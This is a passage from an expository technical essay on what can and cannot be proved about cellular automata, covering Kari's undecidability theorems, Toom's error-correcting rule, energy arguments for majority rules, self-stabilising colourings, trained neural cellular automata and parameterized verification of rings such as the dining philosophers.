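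If $N$ is nilpotent, it destroys all stored rows within a bounded time, and the two machines have the limit sets of $A$ and $B$. If $N$ is not nilpotent, some stored rows survive until the timer releases them, however late that is. Both machines can then produce, arbitrarily late, every row that fits in storage, and they have the same limit set. The supposed algorithm would therefore give different answers for the two machines exactly when $N$ is nilpotent, so it would decide nilpotency, contradicting the earlier theorem.

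Guillon and Richard find one exception for two-state automata, the property that every row has a predecessor. An algorithm can decide whether a one-dimensional automaton has this property. This doesn't contradict Kari's theorem, because that theorem allows any number of states, and the limit set alone then doesn't determine whether every row has a predecessor. For example, the set of all rows of 0s and 1s can be the limit set of a two-state automaton in which every row has a predecessor, or of a three-state automaton in which some rows have none.

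The theorem concerns which configurations keep appearing. *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (2009) points out that it doesn't cover every question about how an automaton moves among them. Ignoring exceptional starts doesn't make prediction much easier. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) proves a similar result for the configurations that typical starts approach, with "typical" defined topologically.

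### Reversing one step

Questions that don't involve a long run can also be undecidable. A rule is reversible if no two configurations have the same successor, so the present always determines the past. An algorithm can test whether a one-dimensional rule is reversible. Wikipedia's *Reversible cellular automaton* credits the first such algorithm to Amoroso and Patt in 1972.

*Tutorial on cellular automata* (Ollinger, 2024) teaches a later method that uses a diagram of overlapping blocks. For a rule with one neighbour on either side, we read two rows from left to right together, remembering only the last two cells of each. With two states, each row has four possible two-cell blocks, so there are 16 pairs of blocks. We draw an arrow from one pair to another if adding a cell to each row takes us from the first pair to the second and the rule gives both rows the same output there. Two different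 rows with the same successor exist if and only if some path, endless in both directions, passes through a pair whose blocks differ. A computer can check this quickly because the diagram is finite. In Rule 90, the rows of all 0s and all 1s both lead to all 0s, which appears in the diagram as an arrow from the pair (00, 11) back to itself.

A two-dimensional grid has no single direction in which to read it, and Kari proved that no algorithm can test every two-dimensional rule for reversibility. His proof again starts with an arbitrary set of tiles. Each cell holds one of these tiles, an arrow tile from a special set, and a bit. If both tiles match their neighbours, the cell XORs its bit with the bit of the cell its arrow points to. Otherwise the bit stays the same.

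If the given tiles can cover the plane, the automaton isn't reversible, because two different grids lead to the same one. We can fill the grid with correct tilings and set every bit to 0 or every bit to 1, and in both cases the bits all become 0.

Suppose instead that two different grids have the same successor. Only the bits ever change, so the grids must differ in the bit of some cell. That cell's tiles must match, or its bit would stay different. The cell its arrow points to must also hold different bits in the two grids, or the XOR wouldn't remove the difference. The same reasoning applies to every cell along the path of arrows. Kari designed the arrow tiles so that any such path without a mismatch fills squares of every size. The given tiles can therefore cover squares of every size, and so the whole plane. The automaton is reversible exactly when the tiles can't cover the plane, and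 no algorithm can decide whether a given set of tiles can.

Even after checking every line of a two-dimensional rule's table, we have no general method for answering some yes-or-no questions about one update of the whole plane. Wolfram's note *Undecidability in cellular automata* draws the same contrast between one and two dimensions more broadly. Questions about a finite number of steps tend to be decidable for one-dimensional automata, even with infinite rows, but in two dimensions questions about a single step are often undecidable, including whether any configuration stays unchanged.

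In one dimension, we can reliably answer only short-term questions from the rule. Lukkarila's *Sensitivity and Topological Mixing are Undecidable for Reversible One-dimensional Cellular Automata* shows that no general method can tell whether small changes to the starting state will have large effects later, even if we know the rule is reversible.

### Computational irreducibility and weak emergence

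In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, Wolfram (1984) sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes, according to whether they typically settle into a uniform state, settle into simple repeating patterns, look random, or produce local structures that interact in complicated ways. He suggested that the fourth class is probably universal, which would make its behaviour over unlimited time undecidable. He later argued that most systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are "computationally irreducible", meaning that no method can predict what they will do with much less work than running them.

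If a predictor could outrun every universal system, it could also outrun any computer running the predictor itself, and repeating this would make any computation as fast as we liked. This argument shows only that some computations have no large shortcut, not that a given rule usually lacks one.

The idea also has no agreed exact definition. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* comes close to one by treating a rule as hard to predict if no fast parallel algorithm exists. It calls explicit simulation the fastest method for such rules, but that can't be literally true. For any two-state rule with one neighbour on either side, a table of all 4,096 blocks of 12 cells can give the middle four cells four steps later, so each lookup replaces 16 updates. HashLife, a program Gosper devised for Life, stores results for recurring blocks and can skip enormous numbers of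 steps on regular patterns. A sensible definition would have to ignore constant-factor savings and specify which starting patterns it covers. Israeli and Goldenfeld's groupings raise a further difficulty, because a rule that is hard to predict exactly in full may still be predictable in part, though they stress that they haven't reduced Rule 110 to a decidable system.

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define weak emergence. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts, their rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Weak emergence explains why somebody who knows the whole rule may still have to run it, without adding any mysterious force to the parts.

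One objection to this definition is that it describes what people don't know rather than anything about the system. Bedau answers that it depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. That makes the definition objective but hard to apply, because to call a property weakly emergent we have to know that it can't be derived without simulation. Rule 90's nested triangles don't qualify, even though they look like a standard example of emergence, because the doubling argument derives them without simulation.

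The definition also leaves unclear what counts as simulation. For example, the proof that Gosper's glider gun grows forever simulates 30 steps and reasons about the rest. The definition seems too broad as well. The exact arrangement of a random-looking Life board after 1,000 steps may well be impossible to derive without simulation, but few people would call it an emergent pattern. The definition adds little for predicting a trained automaton, because we would still need to know whether a derivation shorter than simulation exists.

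### A grid with 2.65 million bits

Kari's theorems don't tell us whether any particular trained rule is hard to predict. They rule out one method that works for every rule, and some classes of rule allow proofs that their runs settle or repair themselves. Cook's theorem does concern a particular rule, but it needs an infinite row. (The limits of checking groups of communicating processes also depend on letting the group grow without bound.)

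The trained automata in the literature run on finite grids. A 72×72 grid with 16 channels per cell, each stored as a 32-bit number, holds

$$72 \times 72 \times 16 \times 32 = 2{,}654{,}208 \text{ bits}.$$

It therefore has $2^{2{,}654{,}208}$ possible states. If there is no random mask and the computer always rounds numbers the same way, each state has exactly one successor. Some state must eventually recur, and the run repeats from then on. A program can simulate the run until that happens and determine whether it ever reaches a given picture, keeps it or dies out. Questions about all starting states are also decidable, because there are finitely many. With a random mask, a state can have many successors, but only finitely many, so probabilities are also computable in principle.

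Enumerating every state is infeasible because the number of states has about 799,000 decimal digits. A machine that checked a billion billion states per second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^36. A single run may repeat after a few thousand steps, in which case simulation quickly settles the question for that run, but little can be inferred from it about the others.

A guarantee about all starting states therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on checking each one. A larger grid doesn't necessarily make such an argument harder. The proof that Rule 90 always leaves an even number of live cells works for a ring of 2,654,208 cells as well as for a ring of ten. Whether a similar argument exists for a trained rule depends on the rule.

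### Are trained rules among the hard cases?

Miotti and colleagues trained a circuit on all 512 possible 3×3 blocks of Life cells. The circuit computes Life exactly, so on an infinite grid it inherits Life's undecidable questions. That is expected, since they trained it to copy a universal rule. It's less clear what happens when training rewards only a result.

Béna, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata*, set out to train an NCA for general-purpose computation. They divided each cell's state into a part that changes during a run and a part that doesn't, which they call hardware. The hardware is learned during training and can differ from cell to cell. It determines how strongly each of several small networks contributes to the cell's update:

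$$\Delta S = \sum_{h} \alpha_h V_h,$$

where $V_h$ is the change proposed by network $h$ and the weights $\alpha_h$ come from the hardware. All cells share the same networks, but a cell in the input area can use a different mixture from one in the output area.

The team trained one such rule to copy matrices from one part of the grid to another and to multiply, transpose and rotate them. In one version, the hardware consists of learned markers for inputs, outputs and task type, which the team places by hand. They could rearrange the markers to make the automaton copy a matrix into several corners at once, which it hadn't done in training.

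The researchers then used the automaton to run a simple handwritten-digit classifier, which multiplies the image by a 784×10 weight matrix and picks the largest of the ten results. The automaton had trained only on 8×8 matrices, so they split the large multiplication into small ones, ran these on the grid and combined the results. The original classifier was 84% accurate, and the automaton's version was about 60% accurate. The two gave the same answer for about 69% of the images.

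This shows that an NCA can learn useful operations, but it isn't evidence of universality, which Béna and colleagues present as a goal. A universal machine has to store results, use them to choose its next operation, and continue for as long as the computation requires. Here, the researchers split up the problem, combined the answers, and replaced the hardware between operations when they chained several together.

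Numerical error is a further obstacle. A glider in Rule 110 is exactly the same pattern after a million steps, so Cook's construction can run indefinitely, but an NCA's numbers can drift slightly at every step. Béna and colleagues attribute the classifier's lost accuracy to errors that spread through many small multiplications. They also note that nobody has proved that Lenia or SmoothLife, two hand-designed automata with smoothly varying states, is universal, although they think both probably are.

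An NCA can be universal despite small errors, because the network can push values back towards 0 or 1 after each step, as digital circuits do with voltages. Springer and Kenyon's hand-set network computes Life exactly, so an NCA with suitable filters and enough units could also compute Life, which is universal. Nobody seems to have shown whether training on a lizard or a digit ever produces a universal rule.

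One way to find out would be to look in a trained rule for the two things Cook used in Rule 110: patterns that carry signals over any distance, and collisions that act on them reliably. Finding both would suggest that the rule is a hard case, but a failed search would prove little, because researchers studied Rule 110 for years before anyone had a proof.

Whether a rule leads to undecidable questions might not matter for the starts people care about. Suppose someone added two hidden channels to a lizard-growing NCA, one for a switch and one for a bit. Cells with the switch on would run the Game of Life on their bits, and cells with it off would grow the lizard as before. If the seed cell's switch were off, the automaton would pass every test that begins from the seed. Other starts would lead to undecidable questions on an infinite grid, but this would not prevent a proof that every run from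 the seed produces a lizard.

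## Proofs that a given rule repairs or settles

No algorithm can predict the long run of every rule, but mathematicians have proved guarantees for particular rules. One example is Toom's rule, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and at each step takes the majority value among itself, its north neighbour and its east neighbour. If all but finitely many cells have the same value, the rule eventually changes the rest to match.

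### Islands of wrong cells

Suppose every cell is 0 except for a 2×2 island of 1s. The island vanishes in three steps.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of the island | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Bottom row of the island | 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 |

At step 1, the top-right cell has 0s to its north and east, so it becomes 0. Each of the other three cells has a 1 to its north or east, which forms a majority with its own 1, so it stays 1. The top-left and bottom-right cells become 0 at step 2, and the bottom-left cell becomes 0 at step 3. The 0s around the island never change, because each of them reads at most one 1.

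We can prove the same for any finite island by drawing a triangle around it, with a vertical side on the left, a horizontal side at the bottom and a sloping side facing north-east. A cell to the left of the triangle stays 0 because its north neighbour is also to the left of the triangle, and two 0s are a majority. A cell below the triangle stays 0 because its east neighbour is also below it. Each cell along the sloping side has its north and east neighbours outside the triangle, so it becomes 0. The sloping side therefore moves inward at every step until nothing is left. A 100×100 island takes 199 steps. The rule treats 0 and 1 alike, so islands of 0s in a grid of 1s disappear in the same way.

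The island must be finite, since a horizontal stripe of 1s that crosses the whole grid never changes. The choice of neighbours matters too. If each cell takes the majority among itself and its four nearest neighbours, a 2×2 island of 1s stays forever, because the five values include three 1s for every cell inside the island and at least four 0s for every cell outside it.

### Toom's theorem

Toom found a general condition that separates these two cases. It applies to monotone rules, in which changing inputs from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Majority votes are monotone, but the Game of Life isn't, because a fourth live neighbour can kill a cell.

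Toom called a rule an eroder if it removes every finite island of 1s from a grid of 0s. In 1980 he proved that a monotone two-state rule can keep an infinite grid close to all 0s, despite a low rate of random errors, if and only if it is an eroder. For an eroder, the probability that any given cell is wrong stays below a limit that shrinks to zero with the error rate, even if all the errors favour the same value. If the rule isn't an eroder, errors that only turn cells to 1 eventually fill the grid with 1s, however rare they are.

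Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2022), in *Peierls bounds from Toom contours*, describe how to test from the rule itself whether it is an eroder. We write errors as 1s and list the smallest groups of neighbours that force a cell to become 0 whenever they are all 0. We then draw the smallest convex shape around each group. The rule is an eroder exactly when no point belongs to all the shapes.

- In Toom's rule, any two of the three cells force the result. The shapes are the three sides of a triangle, which have no common point, so the rule passes.
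- In the five-cell majority, any three cells force the result. Every such group contains either the centre cell or two cells on opposite sides of it, so all the shapes contain the centre and the rule fails.

The common point can lie between cells. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, gives a rule that sets a cell to 0 if both cells on either diagonal of a 2×2 block are 0, and to 1 otherwise. The diagonals cross between the four cells, so this rule fails as well.

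The test checks only the shared rule and takes a few minutes by hand, but it proves how the collective behaves on an infinite grid, both for every finite island and under small random errors.

Proving resistance to continuing errors is much harder than the triangle argument. In outline, the proof traces a wrong cell back to a set of earlier errors that explains it. It shows that at most $c^k$ arrangements of $k$ errors can do so, for some constant $c$. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, each arrangement has a probability of at most $\varepsilon^k$, so the chance that the cell is wrong is at most

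$$c\varepsilon + (c\varepsilon)^2 + (c\varepsilon)^3 + \dots = \frac{c\varepsilon}{1-c\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $1/c$, the chance is at most 1 in 9.

The constant is large, so the proven error rates are far below what the rule seems to tolerate. For errors in one direction, Toom's rule provably keeps some trace of its starting value at rates below $3^{-21}$, or about one in ten billion. Swart and colleagues report that a companion paper raises this bound to one in 12,000, while simulations suggest a limit of about one in 19.

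Simulations also suggest that the five-cell majority keeps its starting value if errors to 0 and to 1 are equally likely, but whether it does is a long-standing open problem. Gács explains informally why the balance matters. Under balanced errors, an island of width $n$ shrinks at a speed of about $1/n$. Errors biased toward the island's value push its edge outward at a constant speed, so a large enough island grows.

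### Where the theorem stops

Without monotonicity, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rule is an eroder, even in one dimension, and removing islands no longer guarantees resistance to errors. Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed a one-dimensional rule that isn't monotone and removes finite islands of both kinds, but Kihong Park showed that it fails when errors strongly favour one value. The guarantee can also fail when cells have more than two states. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) notes that Toom found an eroder with three states per cell that doesn't withstand errors.

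The theorem is still useful for designing rules. *Squeezing codes* (2025) uses it to prove that several new rules retain their starting value despite errors, provided that all cells update together. Most neural cellular automata instead use a random update mask, which makes cells skip updates at random. According to Swart and colleagues, the mathematician Lawrence Gray gave convincing arguments that skipped updates can make an eroder unstable and can make a non-eroder stable.

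Toom's rule still repairs errors when cells skip updates. The triangle argument needs only a small change, because a cell outside the triangle stays 0 if it skips an update, and the sloping side moves inward once every cell on it has updated. Gray proved separately that the rule withstands a low rate of continuing errors when cells update at random moments.

Rules that each repair the grid on their own may fail to do so when cells mix them. Toom's rule has four versions, which read the north and east, north and west, south and west, or south and east neighbours. Each version passes the test. Swart and colleagues conjecture that if every cell picks one of the four at each step with equal probability, the mixture is unstable, because no direction of shrinking remains on average.

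### Computing with unreliable cells

Keeping a grid uniform preserves only one bit, but Gács and John Reif showed in 1988 how to use Toom's rule to protect a whole computation. They take any one-dimensional automaton and copy each of its cells across a plane, which makes a three-dimensional grid. At each step, Toom's rule corrects errors within each plane, and then the original rule runs along the lines that cross the planes.

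The number of copies needed is moderate. If the original computation uses $S$ cells for $T$ steps, each cell needs a number of copies proportional to $\log^2(ST)$. For 1,000 cells and a million steps, this squared logarithm is about 900 in base 2. The result is again proven only for very low error rates. *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) requires a rate below $1/(32\cdot 24^8)$, or about one in 3.5 trillion.

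In one dimension, no monotone rule removes both islands of 0s and islands of 1s, so error correction needs a more complex construction. The automaton in Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* groups its cells into blocks that simulate the cells of a more reliable automaton. The simulated cells form blocks too, and so on at every level. Such one-dimensional constructions need a very large number of states per cell, and their proofs are long and complex. Gács writes that finding simpler examples remains an open challenge.

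These constructions guarantee that an unreliable run very probably gives the same result as an error-free one. They don't make the result easier to predict, since the protected automaton can carry out any computation.

### An energy that can only fall

The five-cell majority doesn't repair a 2×2 island, but a different argument proves that it always settles on a finite grid. The argument uses a symmetry that Toom's rule lacks. Under the five-cell majority, if one cell reads another, the second also reads the first and gives it the same weight.

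Let each cell's value $x_i$ be +1 or −1, and let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that cell $i$ gives to cell $j$. At each step, cell $i$ calculates

$$h_i(t) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

and takes the sign of the result as its next value. We assume that the weights are symmetric, so $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$, and that $h_i$ is never zero, so there are no ties. The five-cell majority meets both conditions if we join opposite edges of the grid, because the sum of five values of ±1 is always odd.

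Now define an energy that compares each state with the one before it:

$$E(t) = -\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,x_i(t)\,x_j(t-1).$$

Because the weights are symmetric, we can swap $i$ and $j$ and write $E(t)$ as $-\sum_i x_i(t-1)\,h_i(t)$. At the next step, the energy is $-\sum_i x_i(t+1)\,h_i(t)$. The change is therefore

$$E(t+1)-E(t) = -\sum_i \big[x_i(t+1)-x_i(t-1)\big]\,h_i(t).$$

A cell with the same value as two steps earlier adds nothing to this sum. For any other cell, $x_i(t+1)$ has the same sign as $h_i(t)$ and $x_i(t-1)$ has the opposite sign, so the cell lowers the energy by $2|h_i(t)|$. The energy therefore falls at every step unless the whole grid matches its state two steps earlier. A finite grid has finitely many states, so the energy can't fall forever, and the run must end in a fixed state or a cycle of two states.

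We can also bound how long this takes. On a grid of $N$ cells, the energy is at most $-N$ after the first step and never goes below $-5N$. Each time the energy falls, it falls by at least 2, so it can fall at most $2N$ times. A 100×100 grid therefore settles within about 20,000 steps, although it has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible states.

Both endings occur. The 2×2 island stays fixed, while a checkerboard with single-cell squares reverses at every step because each cell's four neighbours outnumber it. The proof doesn't establish which ending a given start leads to or guarantee any particular final pattern. Nakar and Ron (2025), in *Characterizing and Testing Configuration Stability in Two-Dimensional Threshold Cellular Automata*, worked out the structure of the patterns that the five-cell majority leaves unchanged.

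In 1981 Goles and Olivos proved the general result for symmetric weights and any threshold in each cell. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) gives their proof in English. The proof compares the periods of individual cells instead of using an energy. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* treats the same kind of network with a decreasing function like the one above.

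The result depends on when cells update. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) shows a four-cell network that cycles when all cells update together but reaches a fixed state when they take turns. A fixed timetable can also lengthen the cycles. *On Symmetry versus Asynchronism* (2021) proves that symmetric networks updated on a timetable that repeats every three steps can have cycles whose length grows faster than any power of the number of cells.

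With a random mask, the five-cell majority eventually settles into a fixed state on a finite grid. If cells change one at a time, each change lowers the simpler energy $-\tfrac12\sum a_{ij}x_ix_j$, so a series of single changes leads to a fixed state. From any state, there is some chance that the mask picks such a series. Because the grid is finite, this eventually happens, and the run then stays in that fixed state whatever the mask does.

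### Rules that repair colourings

Toom's rule repairs a uniform grid. *Self-stabilisation of Cellular Automata on Tilings* (Fatès, Taati and Marcovici, 2021) looks for rules that repair patterns defined by local conditions, such as colourings in which no cell has the same colour as any of its four nearest neighbours. A repair rule must leave every valid colouring unchanged and turn any colouring with finite damage back into a valid one, though not necessarily the original.

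| Colours | How the rule repairs damage | Repair time for damage $n$ cells across |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Takes the majority of the cell, the cell two places north and the cell two places east | Proportional to $n$ |
| 3 | No rule found | Unknown |
| 4 | Repaints separate 2×2 blocks | At most proportional to $n^2$ |
| 5 or more | Repaints a clashing cell in a colour that none of its neighbours has | Proportional to $n$, or to $\log n$ with random choices |

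With two colours, the only valid colourings are the two checkerboards with single-cell squares. Cells two places apart in a row or column should match, so Toom's rule can run separately on each set of matching cells. If the damage fits in a triangle whose straight sides are $n+1$ cells long, the rule removes it in at most $n+1$ steps.

With five colours, there is always a colour that none of a cell's four neighbours has. The rule repaints a cell if it clashes with its north or east neighbour. Cells that don't clash in these directions keep their colours, and a neighbour that changes avoids the colours next to it, so no new north or east clashes appear. If a cell clashes but its north and east neighbours don't clash with their own north and east neighbours, the cell's clashes in these directions are gone at the next step. As in Toom's rule, the damage shrinks from the north-east.

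Four colours are harder because a cell's neighbours may use all four. But a 2×2 block has a valid filling whatever colours surround it. The rule selects faulty blocks that don't touch each other and refills them. Each step removes at least one clash and creates no new ones. The number of clashes is at most proportional to the area of the damage, so the repair takes at most quadratic time.

With three colours, removing a single clash between neighbouring cells may require changes arbitrarily far away. The colours near the clash don't show how far the changes must reach.

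The random method for five or more colours treats all four directions alike. A cell that clashes with any neighbour repaints itself only with a certain probability, because two clashing cells that always repainted together might keep choosing the same new colour. If the probability is 0.2, a clashing cell has at least an 8% chance per step of repainting while its neighbours keep their colours, which leaves it correct for good. On average, fewer than one of 1,000 clashing cells still clashes after 81 steps, and fewer than one of a million after 162.

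Randomness can also replace a preferred direction when the target is a uniform grid. Fatès and colleagues cite Pippenger's proof that no monotone rule can repair both uniform states if it treats 0 and 1 alike and opposite directions alike. A majority vote among the four neighbours, with a coin toss to settle ties, can repair both. They prove that the expected repair time grows no faster than the cube of the damage's width, and they suspect it grows as the square.

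They also prove that a deterministic rule with a repair time proportional to $n$ can recover from errors scattered at random over an infinite grid, if the errors are rare enough and occur only at the start. They leave the general case of continuing errors open.

Fatès and colleagues construct a set of tiles for which no automaton can repair every damaged tiling in polynomial time unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A fast repair rule for these tiles would also quickly solve one such puzzle, filling a square with tiles that match a given border.

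### The learned checkerboard

The five-gate checkerboard circuit that Miotti and colleagues trained has passed tests of damage, larger grids and random updates, but they give no proof that it always works. Its squares are two cells wide, so the pattern repeats every four cells. The two-colour method of Fatès and colleagues extends to any finite set of repeating patterns. Here, each cell would take the majority of itself, the cell four places north and the cell four places east. A majority of three bits needs only four gates, and the triangle argument proves that this majority rule repairs any finite damage on an infinite grid.

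However, a proof for the majority rule cannot replace one for the learned circuit. The majority rule reads cells four places away and starts from a mostly intact checkerboard, while the circuit reads only the 3×3 block and produces a checkerboard from random bits on a grid with edges.

One way to look for that proof is to track errors instead of bits. In the hand-written three-gate rule, a NOT gate reverses a bit but passes an error on unchanged, so any error in the stripes moves across the grid and off its edge. A person or a program could check whether errors in the learned circuit follow a similarly simple rule. If the hidden bits have stopped changing by the end of a run, the check can use their final values as the correct ones.

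### Could trained rules have such proofs?

Toom's theorem requires a monotone rule, the energy argument requires symmetric weights, and the colouring proofs require a target whose errors a cell can detect in its neighbourhood. Ordinary NCA training requires none of these conditions.

Monotonicity would be especially useful when damage erases cells. Let $S$ be the seed, $L$ the finished picture and $D$ a damaged copy of $L$ in which some values are lower, but none is below the seed's. Then $S \le D \le L$ in every channel, and a monotone rule preserves this order at each step. If the rule leaves $L$ unchanged and the run from $S$ reaches $L$ in $T$ steps, the run from $D$ stays between the run from $S$ and $L$, so it also reaches $L$ within $T$ steps. One simulation from $S$ would therefore be enough to prove that the rule repairs all damage of this kind. With a random mask, the guarantee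 holds for any sequence of masks that takes the seed to $L$.

The growing NCA isn't monotone in any obvious way, because its Sobel filters subtract one side of the block from the other. A designer could instead use filters that only add, and train the network with no negative weights. Such a rule can still grow a detailed picture. For a 20×20 lizard, 40 hidden bits per cell are enough to mark the cell's row and column. Each cell that has a position gives its neighbours theirs, as long as they lie inside the square, and a cell becomes visible if its position belongs to the lizard. This takes only AND and OR gates, which are monotone. But if cells keep every bit they receive, a false position spreads to other cells and never disappears, so the rule would restore missing cells but not remove wrong ones. Extending Toom's theorem to real-valued channels would be hard, since it already fails with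 three states.

The Sobel filters also break symmetry, because a cell counts its left neighbour with a minus sign while that neighbour counts the cell with a plus sign. A designer could instead define an energy as a sum of local terms and have every update move the channels in the direction that lowers it, in steps small enough that the energy never rises. The three models that Kvalsund and Stovold studied ended in small oscillations, so they can't have an energy that falls whenever the state changes. An energy would guarantee only that the automaton settles. Training would still have to make the lizard a resting state and remove unwanted ones like the 2×2 island.

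A lizard pattern can't be checked locally from its colours alone, because many cells inside the body look alike. Hidden channels could store each cell's position, since the 1,600 positions on a 40×40 grid fit in 11 bits. A cell could then compare its position and colour with those of its neighbours, and training could penalize disagreements. An empty grid would still have to pass every local check so that empty space stays empty, so no such rule could bring back a lizard after complete erasure. Mistakes can also be much easier to find than to repair. In a three-colouring, for example, neighbouring cells with the same colour are easy to detect, but Fatès and colleagues found no rule that always repairs them.

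## Checking a collective of any size by machine

Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers sit around a circular table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. Suppose they all follow the same rule: take the left chopstick, then the right one, eat, and put both down. A philosopher who dines alone always gets to eat. But if everyone takes a left chopstick before anyone takes a right one, each waits forever for a chopstick that a neighbour won't put down before eating.

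The hand proofs for Toom's rule and for colourings cover grids of any size, but each needed its own idea. Computer scientists who study programs that run side by side have looked for methods that a machine can apply, and the dining philosophers problem is one of their standard tests. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists several remedies, including a waiter, extra forks and a seat that always stays empty, but none of them improves the shared rule. The empty seat works because it leaves one fork free, so the philosopher who lacks only that fork can eat.

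### Identical philosophers need chance

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic rule can solve the problem if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and share information only with their neighbours. If a scheduler goes around the table and lets each philosopher perform one action per round, they all attempt the same action in the first round. If that action involves the left chopstick, only one philosopher touches each chopstick in that round, so they all find the same situation and end the round in the same state. The same is true of every later round. If one philosopher ever got both chopsticks, all of them would hold two at the end of that round, which is impossible because there are only as many chopsticks as philosophers.

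Lehmann and Rabin's solution is to let each hungry philosopher toss a coin:

- Choose left or right at random, wait until that chopstick is free and take it.
- If the other chopstick is free, take it too and eat.
- Otherwise, put the first chopstick down and toss again.

With this rule, whenever someone is hungry, someone will eventually eat with probability one. This holds even if an adversary who knows every past toss decides who acts next, provided everyone keeps getting turns. In the proof, random tosses keep producing pairs of neighbours who have each chosen the chopstick on the side away from the other. If both are still waiting, the chopstick between them is free, and the first to get an outer chopstick can then take the middle one and eat.

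The guarantee doesn't cover each individual, because an adversary can starve all but one of the philosophers with probability one. Lehmann and Rabin therefore note that no local argument could show that one of several philosophers sitting in a row will eat. They prevented starvation with a second rule, in which philosophers signal their hunger and give way to a hungry neighbour if they ate more recently than the neighbour did.

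They also described their proof as "only the last one in a sequence of incorrect proofs", which is a good reason to have a machine check such arguments.

### Why checking each size isn't enough

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, comes with a model of the randomized philosophers, and its published example has three. Each philosopher has 12 numbered states, so three have at most 12^3 = 1,728 combinations. Ten would have up to about 62 billion, and a successful check of ten still wouldn't show that the result holds for eleven.

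Parameterized verification means checking whether a property holds for every number of members. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that this is undecidable in general. A group of $n$ members can simulate a Turing machine with $n$ tape cells, with each member storing one symbol. The members' rule can be written so that the group raises an alarm if the machine halts and stops without one if it runs out of tape. A machine that halts uses only finitely many cells, so some large enough group will raise the alarm. The statement "no group ever raises the alarm" is therefore true exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. As in Kari's theorems, the difficulty is covering infinitely many cases at once, because a computer can in principle check any one finite group.

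### Rings that pass a token

E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found an important case that a machine can check for groups of any size. Identical members with finitely many states sit in a ring and communicate only by passing a token in one direction. The token carries no message, and every member that receives it must eventually pass it on. The property being checked may use "always" and "eventually" but not "at the next step". Under these conditions there is a cutoff, a group size such that checking groups up to that size shows whether the property holds for all larger groups. *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) gives the cutoffs for four kinds of property.

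| The property concerns | Largest ring to check |
|---|---|
| Every member by itself | 2 |
| Every member and the next one in the ring | 3 |
| Every pair of members | 4 |
| Every member, the next one and any other | 5 |

Suppose the members of a ring control access to a shared printer. "Every request is eventually granted" concerns single members, and "no two members grant access at the same time" concerns pairs. If both properties hold in rings of up to four members, they hold in a ring of a million.

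Suppose a property concerns only two members of the ring. The others affect these two only by delaying the token's arrival. If the property doesn't depend on the number of steps, it makes no difference whether one member or a thousand causes the delay. It matters only whether another member is between the two on each side. A ring of four can have a member on both sides, and smaller rings cover the remaining arrangements.

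Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, extended this reasoning to other networks. For properties of every choice of $k$ members, they give cutoffs of $2k$ for rings and $k+1$ for stars and for networks where every member is connected to every other. But small changes to the system remove the cutoff and make the problem undecidable. This happens even in one-way rings if the token carries a single bit, and in two-way rings if members can choose where to send the token and from which side to accept it. Cells in a cellular automaton read their neighbours' whole states at every step, which is far more than a bit, so no cutoff of this kind can cover all cellular automata.

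Cutoffs can also help people design members. Jacobs and Bloem searched for a member that works in a small ring, relying on a cutoff to guarantee that it would also work in every larger one. No algorithm can always determine whether a suitable member exists, even for rings of two, but their search found a simple arbiter, a program that shares out access as in the printer example. Training an NCA is also a search for a shared rule, but no such theorem guarantees that a rule that succeeds on a small grid will succeed on larger ones.

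Other methods look for a cutoff specific to the system being checked. Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov describe cutoffs that grow with the size of the member's program, for systems whose members act only after testing the states of all the others. In *All for the Price of Few*, Abdulla, Haziza and Holík examine the system from the viewpoint of a few members and detect during the check when adding more would make no difference.

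Studying one member can be enough to tell whether a collective can deadlock, meaning that nobody can act. *Local Reasoning for Global Convergence of Parameterized Rings* (Farahat and Ebnenasir, 2011) gives an exact condition for rings of any size in terms of the local states of a representative member. For example, we can list the situations in which a left-first philosopher is stuck, and draw an arrow between two situations if they can occur side by side. A deadlocked table of $n$ philosophers is then a closed path of $n$ arrows. "Holds the left chopstick while a neighbour holds the right one" can occur next to a copy of itself, so it has an arrow back to itself. Following that arrow $n$ times gives a closed path for any $n$, so tables of every size can deadlock.

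Livelock, in which members keep acting but never reach their goal, is much harder to rule out. No algorithm can detect it in every one-way ring, even when the members are deterministic. Similarly, for cellular automata on a ring, a diagram of neighbouring situations can show every state that never changes, but not every cycle of unknown length.

### Promises between neighbours

Assume-guarantee reasoning checks a member under assumptions about its neighbours, then checks that the neighbours satisfy those assumptions. Let $G_i(t)$ mean that member $i$ keeps a certain promise at step $t$. For a ring, we need to prove two things about the shared rule:

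$$G_i(0), \qquad G_{i-1}(t)\wedge G_i(t)\wedge G_{i+1}(t)\ \Rightarrow\ G_i(t+1).$$

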